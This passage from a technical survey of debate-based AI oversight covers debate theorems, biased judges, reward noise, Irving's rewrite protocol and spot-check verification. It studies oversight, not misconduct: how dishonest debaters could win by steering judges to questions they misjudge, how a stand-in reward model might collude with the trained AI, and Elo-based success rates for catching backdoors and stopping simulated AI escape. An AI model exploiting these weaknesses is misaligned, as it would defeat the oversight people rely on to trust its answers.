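- Larger misstatements that B or the verifier's sample fails to expose add at most 1/25.
- B aborts by mistake, when A's probability was accurate enough, with probability at most 1/50.

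The total is exactly 2/5. With d = 15K, the same proof gives a soundness of 0.46 and a completeness of 0.576. These are on either side of 1/2, so a majority over enough runs would still work, and for K = 1 a check would need only 199,000 samples. The proof also uses a loose bound on sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard sharper bound, gives the verifier the same confidence with a sixth of the samples, or about 33,000. Better constants would not remove the factor K², because halving the error in an estimated probability takes about four times as many samples.

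The human has to answer these questions only if B aborts. In the paper's plan for using a trained system, nobody answers them. The debate still takes place, and people trust A's output as long as B does not abort.

A version of the theorem also exists in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Irving (2023) announced it in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calling the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step". The Lean version uses an external coin toss instead of combining numbers from the two debaters. Its constants also differ, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean constants. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the description that accompanies the code, the proof counts only oracle queries as time and does not cover memory use. It also defines the Lipschitz condition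 slightly differently, which makes the theorem a little stronger.

When Irving announced the Lean version, he gave its soundness as 3/5. He meant the chance of rejecting a false claim, so this is the same guarantee as the paper's 2/5 chance of accepting one.

### When most people are wrong

In this model, the human's answer frequencies define what counts as correct. Suppose clause 412 is dangerous, but 70% of lawyers would approve it. A majority of 11 lawyers approves it with probability 0.92. If the other 999 clauses are good and lawyers judge each of them correctly with probability 0.9, the 11-lawyer instructions accept the contract with probability 0.69. That is above 2/3, so the contract belongs to L by definition. An honest A states 0.7 for clause 412, B has nothing to dispute, and the theorem guarantees that A wins with probability at least 3/5. A verifier that runs the debate many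 times and takes the majority verdict will almost certainly approve the dangerous contract.

The majority of human judges is sometimes wrong. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), only 29% of judges reached the right verdict on one of the stories they assessed.

The Lipschitz condition offers some protection against small errors. Because it compares O with every other oracle, it applies when O is the actual human and O′ is the ground-truth oracle. If the human's probability of answering yes is never more than δ away from the ground truth's, M's chance of accepting is never more than Kδ away from what it would be with the ground truth. For example, suppose K = 1 and the human answers every question correctly with probability 0.9, so δ = 0.1. If M accepts a contract with probability above 2/3 when it consults the human, it would accept that contract with probability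 above 0.56 when it consults the ground truth.

The bound gives no useful protection against a single large error. If most people are wrong about clause 412, the human's probability for that clause is more than 1/2 away from the truth, so even with K = 1 the bound allows M's chance of accepting to be off by more than 1/2. Instructions that use only the answer about clause 412 have K = 1, and they give the wrong verdict whenever that answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues instead require robustness, meaning that M's output must stay the same when a small fraction of the answers change completely. Instructions that depend on one clause do not meet this condition.

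The model also assumes that the debaters know the human's answer frequencies very accurately. For K = 1, the proof needs an honest A to be within 1/1,200 of the true probability, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point. If A honestly states 0.76 where the true figure is 0.75, B can abort and will almost certainly win. In the proof, A reaches the required accuracy by querying the oracle about 50 million times per step if M has 1,000 steps. In training, A has to rely on its own predictions instead. Averaging more predictions reduces noise but doesn't correct a mistaken belief about what people think. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may overestimate the power of AI systems here, and ask whether debaters could manage with an approximately correct oracle.

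The Lipschitz condition does not control large errors on a subset of questions, and the 2023 paper leaves this case open. According to the paper, one likely source of such errors is that developers usually replace the human with a reward model, an AI system trained on a limited number of examples to imitate human judgements. The slides by Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors as future work, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) credits Voudouris and colleagues with showing that such errors could let dishonest debaters win.

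## The Boltzmann-rational judge, with and without bias

The stochastic oracle gives each question its own probability of a yes, but leaves the source of those probabilities open. The Boltzmann-rational judge supplies a formula for them, in which the judge usually picks the better side of a debate but makes more mistakes when the two sides are close. Adding one parameter to the formula makes the judge biased. Asking the question repeatedly improves the accuracy of an unbiased judge, but can reduce that of a biased one.

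### The formula and its origins

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether clause 412 is acceptable. Let Δ be the amount by which the right side's case is better than the wrong side's, and let β be the judge's reliability. The judge picks the right side with probability

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

A judge with β = 0 chooses at random with even odds. As β grows, the judge's probability of being right approaches 1, provided that Δ is positive. With β = 1, that probability is 0.50 when Δ = 0, 0.73 when Δ = 1 and 0.95 when Δ = 3.

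The formula comes from the theory of choice. Bradley and Terry used an equivalent one in 1952 to rank items from paired comparisons. Luce derived it in 1959 from the axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. It also follows if a person perceives the quality of each side with random noise, drawn anew each time from a certain distribution. The judge is called Boltzmann-rational after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose law for the energy of particles has the same exponential form.

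AI researchers use the formula to infer people's preferences from their choices. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, call it the typical model of human behaviour for this purpose. A developer who trains a reward model on human verdicts usually looks for the quality scores that make those verdicts most likely under the formula. If the judges have a habit that the formula leaves out, the scores reflect it.

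### Elo ratings for judges and debaters

Elo ratings, best known from chess, use the same formula in other units. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give an overseer the rating E_G and the system it oversees the rating E_H. The overseer then succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and βΔ = 1 corresponds to a lead of about 174 points. But the ratings compare the judge with the debaters, while Δ compares the two sides of one debate.

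Engels and colleagues had 13 language models act as debaters and judges on 20 questions from each of four datasets. On three of the datasets, models with more general ability were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. On the fourth, general ability made little difference in either role. From the fitted ratings, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight succeeds when the strongest system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. They allowed for a chain of overseers, in which each system checks a slightly stronger one and every check has to succeed.

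| Oversight game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding the hidden villain | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in computer code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated wargame | 9.4% |

Debate has a far higher success rate than the other games, but it is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by tossing a coin. In the other games, a judge who tossed a coin would almost never succeed. The debate figure is also an extrapolation, because the general ratings of the models in the experiment spanned only 274 points.

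Engels and colleagues note that some positions may be easier to argue for, whether or not they are true, but leave this problem out of scope. A rating averages over these differences in how easy positions are to argue for.

### Adding a bias

Suppose the judge is inclined to think that cancellation clauses are harmless. This inclination counts for something whatever the debaters say, so a bias term b joins the difference in quality:

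P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Δ + b))).

A negative b works against the right side. Take β = 1, Δ = 1 and b = −1.5. The judge now behaves as if the wrong side's case were better by 0.5, and repetition strengthens the wrong verdict:

| Independent verdicts | Majority is right, no bias | Majority is right, b = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 25 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 101 | above 0.99 | 0.01 |

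With β = 3, an unbiased judge is right 95% of the time, but the biased judge is right only 18% of the time. Training the biased judge to be more consistent would raise β and make its judgments even less accurate.

The outcome depends on whether the bias is larger than the difference in quality. With β = 1 and Δ = 2, the biased judge is right 62% of the time, and repetition helps again. Debate can therefore work with a biased judge if the correct side finds arguments strong enough to outweigh the bias.

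A judge's average success rate may not reveal bias. Suppose the judge favours the familiar answer by 1.5, the familiar answer is right on half the questions, and Δ is always 1. The judge is right 92% of the time when the familiar answer is right and 38% of the time when it is wrong, or 65% overall. A second judge has no bias and is right 65% of the time on every question. Both would have the same Elo rating, 108 points above the debaters. But the majority of 25 verdicts on the same question is right 94% of the time with the unbiased judge and only 55% of the time, averaged over questions, with the biased one.

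Some theories assume that no judge reliably prefers the wrong answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with a method in which two AI systems may change their minds and try to agree. It proves that this method does at least as well as debate when the judge is weak enough and the AI systems are reasonably calibrated. The proof assumes that a judge with no ability chooses correctly between two answers with probability 1/2 and that more ability never lowers this probability, so even the weakest judge does no worse than chance.

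### Do random errors wash out in training?

Buhl and colleagues rely on the distinction between noise and bias in their debate safety case. They argue that only systematic errors are a worry because random errors "should wash out over the course of training", which is true for one kind of random error.

Suppose the judge reverses the correct verdict with the same probability η in every debate. If a win pays +1 and a loss −1, a strategy that would earn R on average from a faultless judge earns (1 − 2η)R. With η = 0.2, a strategy that would win 70% of its debates under a faultless judge wins 62%, and one that would win 40% wins 44%. The ranking of strategies stays the same as long as η is below 1/2.

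The noise slows training. The number of debates needed to detect a given difference between two strategies grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)², so it is about three times as large at η = 0.2 as at η = 0, and 100 times as large at η = 0.45. At η = 1/2 the verdicts contain no information, and above it they reward the worse strategy.

A similar rule holds when the judge accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones at different rates. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study training in which an automatic checker grades each answer. They define J as one minus the sum of the two error rates, which equals 1 − 2η when both rates are η. Wrong answers take over if J is negative. If it is positive, they die out, and noise mainly changes how long this takes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, also gives J as the factor by which errors scale down the training signal.

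Experiments fit this account fairly well. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training runs with artificial errors of both kinds. The peak average score on unit tests was 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, 0.869 with both at 30%, and 0.781 with both at 50%. At 50% J is zero, so 0.781 is roughly what the model could score without learning anything from the verdicts about which answers were correct. That baseline makes up most of the 0.892, and raising both error rates from 5% to 30% removed only about a fifth of the rest. Nearly every figure comes from a single run.

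But a Boltzmann-rational judge does not have a constant error rate, even without a bias. The judge errs most often when the sides are close, and this can reverse the ranking. Take β = 1 and two debaters:

- The careful debater always defends the truth, but its case is only slightly better than its opponent's, by 0.4.
- The showy debater has a case that is better by 3 in 80% of its debates. In the other 20% it defends a falsehood, and its case is worse by 3.

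| Judge | Careful debater wins | Showy debater wins |
|---|---|---|
| Faultless | 100% | 80% |
| One verdict per debate | 60% | 77% |
| Majority of 25 verdicts per debate | 84% | 80% |

With one verdict per debate, training favours the showy debater, even though the judge is unbiased and errs only at random. Training on more debates does not help, because the averages it converges to rank the debaters in the wrong order. Collecting more verdicts on each debate does help, because random errors cancel out when the same judgement is repeated.

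If the judge's bias towards a popular falsehood is larger than the difference in quality, taking more verdicts no longer helps and instead increases the reward for defending the falsehood. The judge's average error rate may still look harmless, because the judge can be right about everything else.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines a mild real case of uneven errors, in which test suites accept some wrong programs, using models from three families. J was positive, and wrong answers did not spread in any family. But the weak tests inflated the measured reward by 8.37 points, and the wrong programs they accepted were characteristic outputs that the models already produced before training. The paper concludes that averages are too coarse to check a reward's quality.

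### When the AI gains something from misbehaving

The rule about J assumes that only the verdict rewards or punishes the AI. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. They borrow from the economics of crime, where an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of getting caught and the punishment if caught. In their model, one AI system, the solver, answers a question. A second, the auditor, may send the answer to a judge, which could be a human or a whole debate.

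The judge condemns a bad answer with probability t and a good one with probability f, with t greater than f. Let q be the probability that the auditor sends an answer to the judge, G the difference in reward between a good and a bad verdict, and Ω the solver's gain from misbehaving, which might come from earlier training that rewarded persuasive but wrong answers. The solver's behaviour can also misfire, so that a good attempt gives a bad answer or the reverse, with probability ε. Training then favours good behaviour if

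q(1 − 2ε)(t − f)G − Ω > 0.

Suppose q = 0.5, ε = 0.1, t = 0.8, f = 0.2, G = 2 and Ω = 0.3. The left side is 0.48 − 0.30 = 0.18, so good behaviour is the better strategy. If the judge instead condemns half of all good answers (f = 0.5), the left side falls to 0.24 − 0.30 = −0.06, and misbehaviour is the better strategy, even though the judge still does better than chance (J = 0.3). When there is a competing incentive, random error can therefore change the outcome of training as well as its speed.

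The developer can make good behaviour the better strategy again by having the auditor send more than 62.5% of answers to the judge, or by raising the stakes, G, above 2.5.

The selection of answers matters too. Agarwal and colleagues propose that the judge see every answer the auditor flags and a random sample of the rest. Good and bad answers may then reach the judge at different rates, q_A for good ones and q_M for bad ones, and the condition becomes

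(1 − 2ε)G(q_M t − q_A f) − Ω > 0.

Suppose the auditor mostly flags good answers, so that the judge sees half of the good ones and a tenth of the bad ones. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the judge is right on 80% of the answers it sees of each kind, but the solver is penalized for 10% of good answers and only 8% of bad ones. The solver therefore does better with bad answers, even if Ω is zero.

The error rates t and f must also be the judge's error rates on the answers that reach the judge. These can differ considerably from the error rates over all answers, as when an opponent steers the human to clause 88. Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver to write code and an auditor to check it, but the verdicts came from running tests, so the experiment does not show how well the method works with a biased judge.

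### Can anyone learn the bias from the verdicts?

A known bias is fairly easy to correct. Suppose β = 1 and the judge is biased against one side by 1.5. That side wins 18% of the verdicts if both cases are equally good, 38% if its case is better by 1, and 8% if its case is worse by 1. So instead of requiring a majority, the verifier can award it the debate when it wins at least five verdicts out of 25. This rule is right 98% of the time when the side deserves to win and 96% when it deserves to lose.

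*Human irrationality* (2021) supports this point with simulated people who have various biases. Assuming that they were all Boltzmann-rational reduced the accuracy of the inferred preferences far more than the biases did when the observer knew about them.

The verifier cannot infer the bias from the verdicts alone. If a side wins 38% of the time, then β(Δ + b) is about −0.5. With β = 1, the side may have the better case by 1 and face a bias of 1.5 against it, or it may have the worse case by 0.5 and face no bias. Collecting more verdicts does not help the verifier tell these cases apart, because both give the same win probability.

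Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a goal and a way of turning goals into actions. For any behaviour and any goal, some way of turning that goal into actions produces exactly that behaviour. Preferring simple explanations does not identify the goal either. If one reasonable explanation is that someone pursues a goal with certain human failings, another of about the same complexity is that they have the opposite goal and pursue it in the opposite way. For example, a judge who usually picks the better argument behaves exactly like one who tries to pick the worse argument and usually fails.

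The theorem depends somewhat on the language used to measure simplicity, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that it fails for some contrived languages. They conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about people that no amount of observed behaviour can supply.

If the judge favours whoever speaks first, the verifier can cancel this bias by running each debate in both orders and averaging the log-odds. The log-odds for the right side are β(Δ + b) in one order and β(Δ − b) in the other, so their average is βΔ. This requires the modest assumption that the order affects only the bias and not the quality of the arguments. Averaging doesn't remove belief bias, because the judge's belief favours the same answer in both orders.

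### How wrong the model of the judge can be

Other theorems establish how far the assumed model can differ from the real person before the conclusions fail. An error in β is the easiest to tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an observer who uses the Boltzmann model with the wrong β still ranks the options correctly. Someone who assumes β = 1 when it is really 0.5 will infer a reward difference of 0.5 when the true difference is 1, which changes the scale but not the order. Similarly, in simulations in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), assuming too low a β made the inferred rewards less accurate, but the behaviour they led to was about as good.

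This requires a single β for all of the person's choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the result to people whose β depends on their goal, but each goal still has just one β. Suppose a judge has β = 2 on familiar topics and β = 1 on unfamiliar ones. A difference of 1 on a familiar topic then looks larger than a difference of 1.5 on an unfamiliar one. The judge still tends to pick the right winner of each debate, but a reward model that compares arguments across topics will rank some of them wrongly.

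Errors in the shape of the model are worse. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model of choice guarantees that a small error in the assumed behaviour leads to a small error in the inferred goal. For example, in a close debate with Δ = 0.02, the right side wins 50.5% of the verdicts. A bias of −0.04 lowers this to 49.5%, so a change of one percentage point in the judge's behaviour reverses the inferred winner.

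Hong and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. They prove that the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average difference between the real and the assumed human behaviour. This holds if both satisfy strong log-concavity, a condition that roughly rules out a person who starts to prefer an option less as its reward rises. They also prove that a tiny change in behaviour, chosen by an adversary, can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. That second theorem requires a continuous range of possible actions, so it fits a judge who gives scores better than one who names a winner.

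Skalse and Abate object that the condition is opaque and that a small squared error can still be serious. Inferring Δ = −0.1 when the truth is 0.1 gives a squared error of only 0.04, but the inferred winner is wrong.

Hong and colleagues consider their adversarial case unlikely in practice because nobody designs a person's biases to fool the observer. Nobody designs a debate judge's biases either, but a debater can steer towards the questions where they matter. An average bound is therefore less reassuring for debate than for observing people's everyday behaviour.

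The observer can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that in the most extreme case this mistake pushes the inferred reward towards the opposite of the true one. An observer would make the same mistake by treating a judge's preference for one of two bad arguments as a preference for it over all the arguments that nobody made.

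### The judge assumptions in the debate safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide the assumption of good human input into the claims that human judgements have bounded systematic error compared with reality, and that the AI model standing in for the human during training has bounded systematic error compared with the human. These biases can add up. If the right side is higher in quality by 1, a bias against it of 0.8 from the human or 0.7 from the stand-in would not reverse the usual verdict, but the two together, at 1.5, would.

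For the first claim, the developer could run trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where the right answers are available and provide the outside information that verdicts alone lack. Buhl and colleagues list three doubts about this approach: the results may not carry over to fields where nobody can check the answers, people may have biases that nobody has thought to look for, and it is unclear how low the error has to be. The formula partly resolves the third doubt, since it requires the bias to be smaller than the difference in quality on the questions that decide debates. A bias that is harmless in lopsided debates may therefore be too large for close ones.

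For the second claim, the main worry is that the stand-in might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the AI being trained. The developer might show that the stand-in cannot do this, but Buhl and colleagues are unsure whether such an argument would work for very capable models.

They expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts of the safety case. Their example is limited to research questions about AI, partly because they expect people to be less biased on these than on value judgements. They also suggest letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get systematically wrong. In the contract debate, an honest defender could then keep clause 88 from a human who would misread it. But a dishonest defender could try to block the one clause that would expose a bad contract, so the protocol would need some way to distinguish questions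 that people would get systematically wrong from those that would merely hurt the defender's case.

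## The judge who is wrong on a small unknown set of questions

Limiting how many questions a debater may block would reduce this danger. Geoffrey Irving proposed a protocol with such a limit in the 2025 post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. It gives the power to the critic instead of the defender and lets the critic change the human's answers. The protocol addresses the case the Lipschitz condition leaves open, where the human is completely wrong, but only about a few questions.

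### The assumption

Irving starts from instructions that would give safe results if the human made no mistakes, or perhaps only random ones, but that fail with the mistakes real people make. The developer can then rewrite the instructions so that they tolerate mistakes, or change the debate protocol. Either approach needs an assumption about the mistakes. Irving's candidate is that the human H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from a distribution μ. With O* as the ground-truth oracle, this means

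P[H(x) ≠ O*(x)] ≤ ε, where x is drawn from μ.

The human judge is wrong on a small set of questions, and nobody knows which ones. If the developer does know where some of the errors are, Irving hopes other methods can deal with them.

For the contract of 1,000 clauses, let μ give each clause equal probability and let ε be 0.01. The human may then misjudge up to ten clauses, and may misjudge them every time they are asked. These may be the clauses where a mistake does the most damage.

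The human in Irving's model may also give different answers to the same question. The simplest way to define "wrong" in that case is to call the human wrong about a question when their most common answer is wrong.

### The critic's right to rewrite answers

As before, A defends the claim and B attacks it. B also chooses a rule R that marks some of the possible questions, subject to two conditions:

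- B may replace the human's answer to a marked question with any other answer, but must leave the rest alone.
- R may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, A wins exactly when A has an argument that survives every rewriting these conditions allow.

Suppose a contract is bad only because of clause 412, which the human approves. In an ordinary debate, B cannot name a clause that the human would reject. Here B marks clause 412, names it and changes the human's yes to a no. The same move works against every false claim. As long as the assumption holds, the human errs on at most a fraction ε of the questions, so B may mark and correct every error. The debate then runs as if the human were the ground-truth oracle, and soundness holds with respect to the truth.

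But B may also change correct answers. If all 1,000 clauses are good and the human approves every one, B can mark any clause, change the yes to a no and win. Completeness therefore fails for every claim that a few changed answers would overturn. With ε = 0.01, B can rewrite ten answers about clauses, which affects various claims as follows:

| A's claim | Clauses the human must judge in A's favour | Clauses that must really be as A claims |
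|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 clauses are acceptable | A cannot win | A cannot win |
| At least 900 clauses are acceptable | 910 | 920 |
| More than half the clauses are acceptable | 511 | 521 |
| At least one clause lets the client cancel | 11 | 21 |

The post does not give these figures, but they follow from its rules. The last column allows for the human's mistakes. If 915 clauses are acceptable, the human may wrongly reject ten of them, which leaves 905. B can then rewrite ten more, which leaves 895, and A loses even though its claim is true.

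### Everyday questions and the questions that debaters choose

The assumption has little meaning until someone specifies μ. It could be a natural distribution, such as the clauses that lawyers see in ordinary work, or the induced distribution of questions that reach the human at the end of debates between trained debaters. Irving warns that these may be very different. Skilled debaters might lead the human to strange questions that rarely come up otherwise, and all of these could be among the small fraction of natural questions that the human gets wrong.

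Steering the debate to a misjudged clause has this effect even when the clauses are ordinary. In the earlier example, the human misjudged one clause in 1,000, but B could name a misjudged clause in about 63% of good contracts, so the human was wrong on about 63% of the questions that came up at the end of debates about good contracts.

The human's error rate on the questions in debates is at most cε, where c is the largest factor by which debate makes any question more common than it is under μ. If B can pick any one of 1,000 equally likely clauses, c can be as high as 1,000. With ε = 0.001, the bound is then 100%, so it gives no guarantee.

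Using the induced distribution as μ removes this gap. The developer can also observe this distribution by running the trained debaters, whereas the natural distribution may be unknown. But the induced distribution changes when the rules do, because rules such as B's right to rewrite answers affect which questions the debaters steer towards. The developer still has to assume that the human is rarely wrong on these questions, which may be ones nobody has studied.

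Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the post, argued that any single error rate is too simple because people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation produces mistakes in a predictable direction. If so, a persuasive debater could raise the human's error rate as well as choose the questions.

### A snapshot of the critic

The rule R is usually too large to write down. If questions are 100 bits long, R has to cover 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Irving's solution borrows from cross-examination and uses a frozen copy of B, nicknamed Cliff, in place of a written rule:

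1. The debaters receive the main question, such as whether the contract is acceptable.
2. The protocol saves a snapshot of B, which is Cliff. To find out whether R marks a question, the protocol asks Cliff and then resets Cliff to the snapshot.
3. The verifier draws sample questions from μ and checks that Cliff does not mark too many of them.
4. A and B debate, and B may set the answer to any question that Cliff marks.

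Cliff never sees the debate, so B cannot wait to learn which clause matters and then mark it. The check in step 3 requires no human judgements, because only Cliff has to respond to the samples. If ε is 1% and Cliff marks 3% of questions, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 30 marked questions, when it should contain about ten at most.

Cliff has to work out in advance which answers to challenge. This may be feasible for 1,000 clauses, but it would take an enormous amount of planning for a decomposition with a trillion leaf questions. B could perhaps make these choices gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but Irving does not know how to arrange this. Different branches can lead to the same question, so the protocol cannot simply give each branch its own share of the allowance.

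Another problem is that a B with limited computing power can mark only sets of questions that have an efficient description, and the human's mistakes may not form such a set. Irving's intuition was that one could still prove something meaningful, though he was not confident.

The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* still lists this problem as open. It calls for a version of the 2025 debate protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in which the critic can prevent questions that exploit systematic human bias. The snapshot idea would also be hard to test with human debaters because, as the companion agenda *Cognitive Science* notes, experimenters cannot fully reproduce snapshots of a person's mental state.

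### Wei Dai's objections

One of Wei Dai's two objections in the comments on Irving's post was that ε is hard to measure, a problem that teams of experts could only partly overcome. Irving also proposed that the developer raise ε until debate stopped making progress on the intended task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it slightly. He conceded that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate that the protocol can tolerate but gives no evidence about the human's actual error rate. For example, debate could work at ε = 0.02 but not at 0.03, while the human is wrong on 5% of questions.

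Dai's other objection is that B may be able to rewrite every answer that bears on the disputed claim. Dai imagines replacing the human with a halting oracle, a black box that correctly determines whether any given computer program eventually stops. The debate is about whether one program, T, stops, and μ is uniform over all programs. The answers that bear on T make up a tiny fraction of all the oracle's answers, so B can rewrite every one of them. A then has little chance of winning unless A can settle the question without the oracle.

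The same thing can happen with contracts. Suppose μ covers a law firm's 1,000 contracts, each with 1,000 clauses. With ε = 0.001, B may rewrite 1,000 of the million answers, enough to change the answer about every clause of the contract under debate. Even a claim with a very wide margin then loses. If the firm restricted μ to the clauses of this one contract, B could rewrite only one answer. But the firm would then need the much stronger assumption that the human misjudges at most one clause of this contract, however unusual the contract is.

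Dai notes that the objection assumes B chooses the rule after seeing the main question, as B does in the version with Cliff. Irving does not address the analogy in his reply. One possible remedy is to make B choose the rule before learning which contract is under debate. B could still mark all the human's mistakes, so false claims would still lose. B could also use one rewrite on each of the 1,000 contracts and defeat every claim that all the clauses in a contract are acceptable. But B would need 51 rewrites to overturn a claim with a margin of 50 clauses, so B could defeat such claims for at most 19 contracts. However, B would have to know the human's mistakes across all million clauses beforehand.

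### Robust computations and spot checks

Chen and colleagues also require the result to hold when a small fraction of the answers are changed, but they use this requirement to remove the opponent, so that a single prover defends the claim. They are concerned that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful.

Suppose the instructions M involve putting ℓ questions to an oracle O. M is ε-robust with O if, for every input of a given length, changing up to εℓ of O's answers does not change M's output. If later questions depend on earlier answers, a changed answer may lead to different questions. O's own answers to those new questions do not count towards εℓ; only deliberate changes do.

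Under this definition, the fraction is taken over all the questions that M asks about the input. Each counts equally, regardless of how often people meet such questions or whether a debater would choose them.

For example, the instructions might accept a contract if at least 900 of its 1,000 clauses are acceptable. They are not robust if some contract has exactly 900 acceptable clauses, because changing one answer can reverse the result. But if every contract has either at least 950 acceptable clauses or at most 849, changing up to 50 answers makes no difference to the result, so the instructions are 0.05-robust.

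Robustness lets the verifier rely on spot checks. In the simplest of the protocols, a prover convinces the verifier in four steps:

1. The prover carries out M, records every question with its answer, and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. The prover can no longer alter the list without changing the fingerprint.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that it has a list with this fingerprint and that M accepts when it uses the answers on the list.
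3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and the prover reveals them.
4. The human answers the questions in these entries. The verifier accepts if all the answers match.

Step 2 needs no formula for human judgement because M reads the answers from a written list, so the rest of its work is an ordinary computation. The spot checks then compare the list with the human's own answers. If more than a fraction ε of the listed answers are false, the chance that every check misses them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below e⁻², or 0.14. If fewer are false, robustness guarantees that they did not change M's output. With ε = 0.05, the human answers 40 questions instead of 1,000. With 90 questions, the chance that every check misses the false answers when they exceed 5% of the list falls below 1%.

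Chen and colleagues prove four main results. In the table, n is the length of the input, D is the length of the longest chain of steps in M, and d is the number of rounds of questions, where later rounds depend on earlier answers. The verifier chooses σ to set the acceptable risk. The table omits constant factors and most logarithmic factors.

| Computation | Prover's computing power | Questions to the oracle | Messages back and forth | Chance that a false claim passes |
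|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, with all questions fixed in advance | Unlimited | σ/ε | D | 2^(−σ) |
| Robust, with questions that depend on earlier answers | Unlimited | σd/ε | dD | 2^(−σ) |
| Robust, of either kind, with cryptography | Polynomial time | 1/ε | Constant | At most 1/2 |
| Any, with a low-degree oracle | Polynomial time | 1 | log n | Negligible |

The protocols in the top two rows do not rely on cryptography, so they also work against a prover that could break it. They use a kind of proof in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long list and rejects if the list is far from every list that M would accept. When the claim is false and M is robust, the true list of answers is far from every list that M would accept. If questions depend on earlier answers, the prover must also send checksums at the start so that it cannot switch between several slightly different lists.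 Avoiding cryptography increases the verifier's computing time, which includes a term proportional to εℓD.

A verifier can also focus its checks on the answers that support the claim. In the example from Li and colleagues about published papers, suppose A says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim when fewer than half do. At least 17 of the 66 answers must then be false, so checking one at random finds a false answer about a quarter of the time. If A lists only 50 papers, as few as one may be false, and a random check would then find it with probability 1/50. Li and colleagues show that ε-robustness is a special case of a broader condition that allows some answers to get more checks than others. They also prove that the debaters' work must grow with the sensitivity of the argument in any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box.

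### Lies and mistakes share the same margin

The theorems of Chen and colleagues compare the prover's list with the answers of the oracle in use. If that oracle is the actual human, the theorems guarantee M(H), the answer reached with the human's judgements, provided M is robust around those judgements. Chen and colleagues motivate robustness partly by noting that people make mistakes, but they do not calculate what happens when the human errs and the prover lies in the same run. By their definition, the human's errors and the prover's lies use up the same margin.

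Suppose the instructions are to accept any contract with at least 900 acceptable clauses, and a bad contract has only 849. If the human judges every clause correctly, the prover needs 51 false entries to reach 900, and a spot check could expose any of them. Each bad clause that the human approves leaves one fewer entry that a spot check could expose, because listing that clause as "acceptable" matches the human's answer.

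| Bad clauses the human approves | False entries the prover still needs | Chance that 40 random checks find none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 41 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 21 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 51 | 0 | 1 |

In general, if M is ε-robust around the true answers and the human is wrong on a fraction δ of them, that leaves a margin of only ε − δ for the prover's lies. The verifier needs about 2/(ε − δ) checks. With ε = 0.05, that is 40 checks for a faultless human, 100 for one who is wrong on 3% of the clauses, and 200 for one who is wrong on 4%. At 5% no margin is left, and checking every clause does not help because the human repeats the same mistakes. B's rewrites and the human's mistakes also add up in Irving's protocol, which is why A needed 920 acceptable clauses to be sure of defending a claim about 900.

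The human's mistakes can also make an honest prover fail. If the human misjudges 3% of clauses and the prover lists the true answers, all 40 checks match with probability 0.30. To be sure of passing, the prover has to list the answers the human would give, including the wrong ones.

Spot checks have an advantage over debate here because the verifier picks the clauses at random, so no opponent can lead the human to the one clause that the human misjudges. If the human wrongly rejects a clause such as clause 88, A loses the debate, but in a spot check that clause counts as only one of the 50 in this margin.

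Lies and mistakes can be added this way only if the list of questions is fixed in advance. If later questions depend on earlier answers, a lie near the start can lead M to questions on which the human is wrong far more often. The relevant error rate is then the human's error rate on the questions M reaches after the lie.

### Claims that one answer can overturn

The claim that every clause is acceptable has no margin, because if a contract has one bad clause, the prover can make M accept it with a single false answer. Forty random checks miss that answer 96% of the time.

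Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) prove in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that a cleverer protocol cannot solve this problem in general. This is the preprint of the 2025 result that Chen and colleagues cite. The ROM is the random oracle model, in which a black box gives random but fixed answers. For any t, there are t-step computations that a single prover cannot prove to a verifier who asks the oracle far fewer than t questions, even if the two exchange many messages and the protocol only has to withstand provers with limited computing power.

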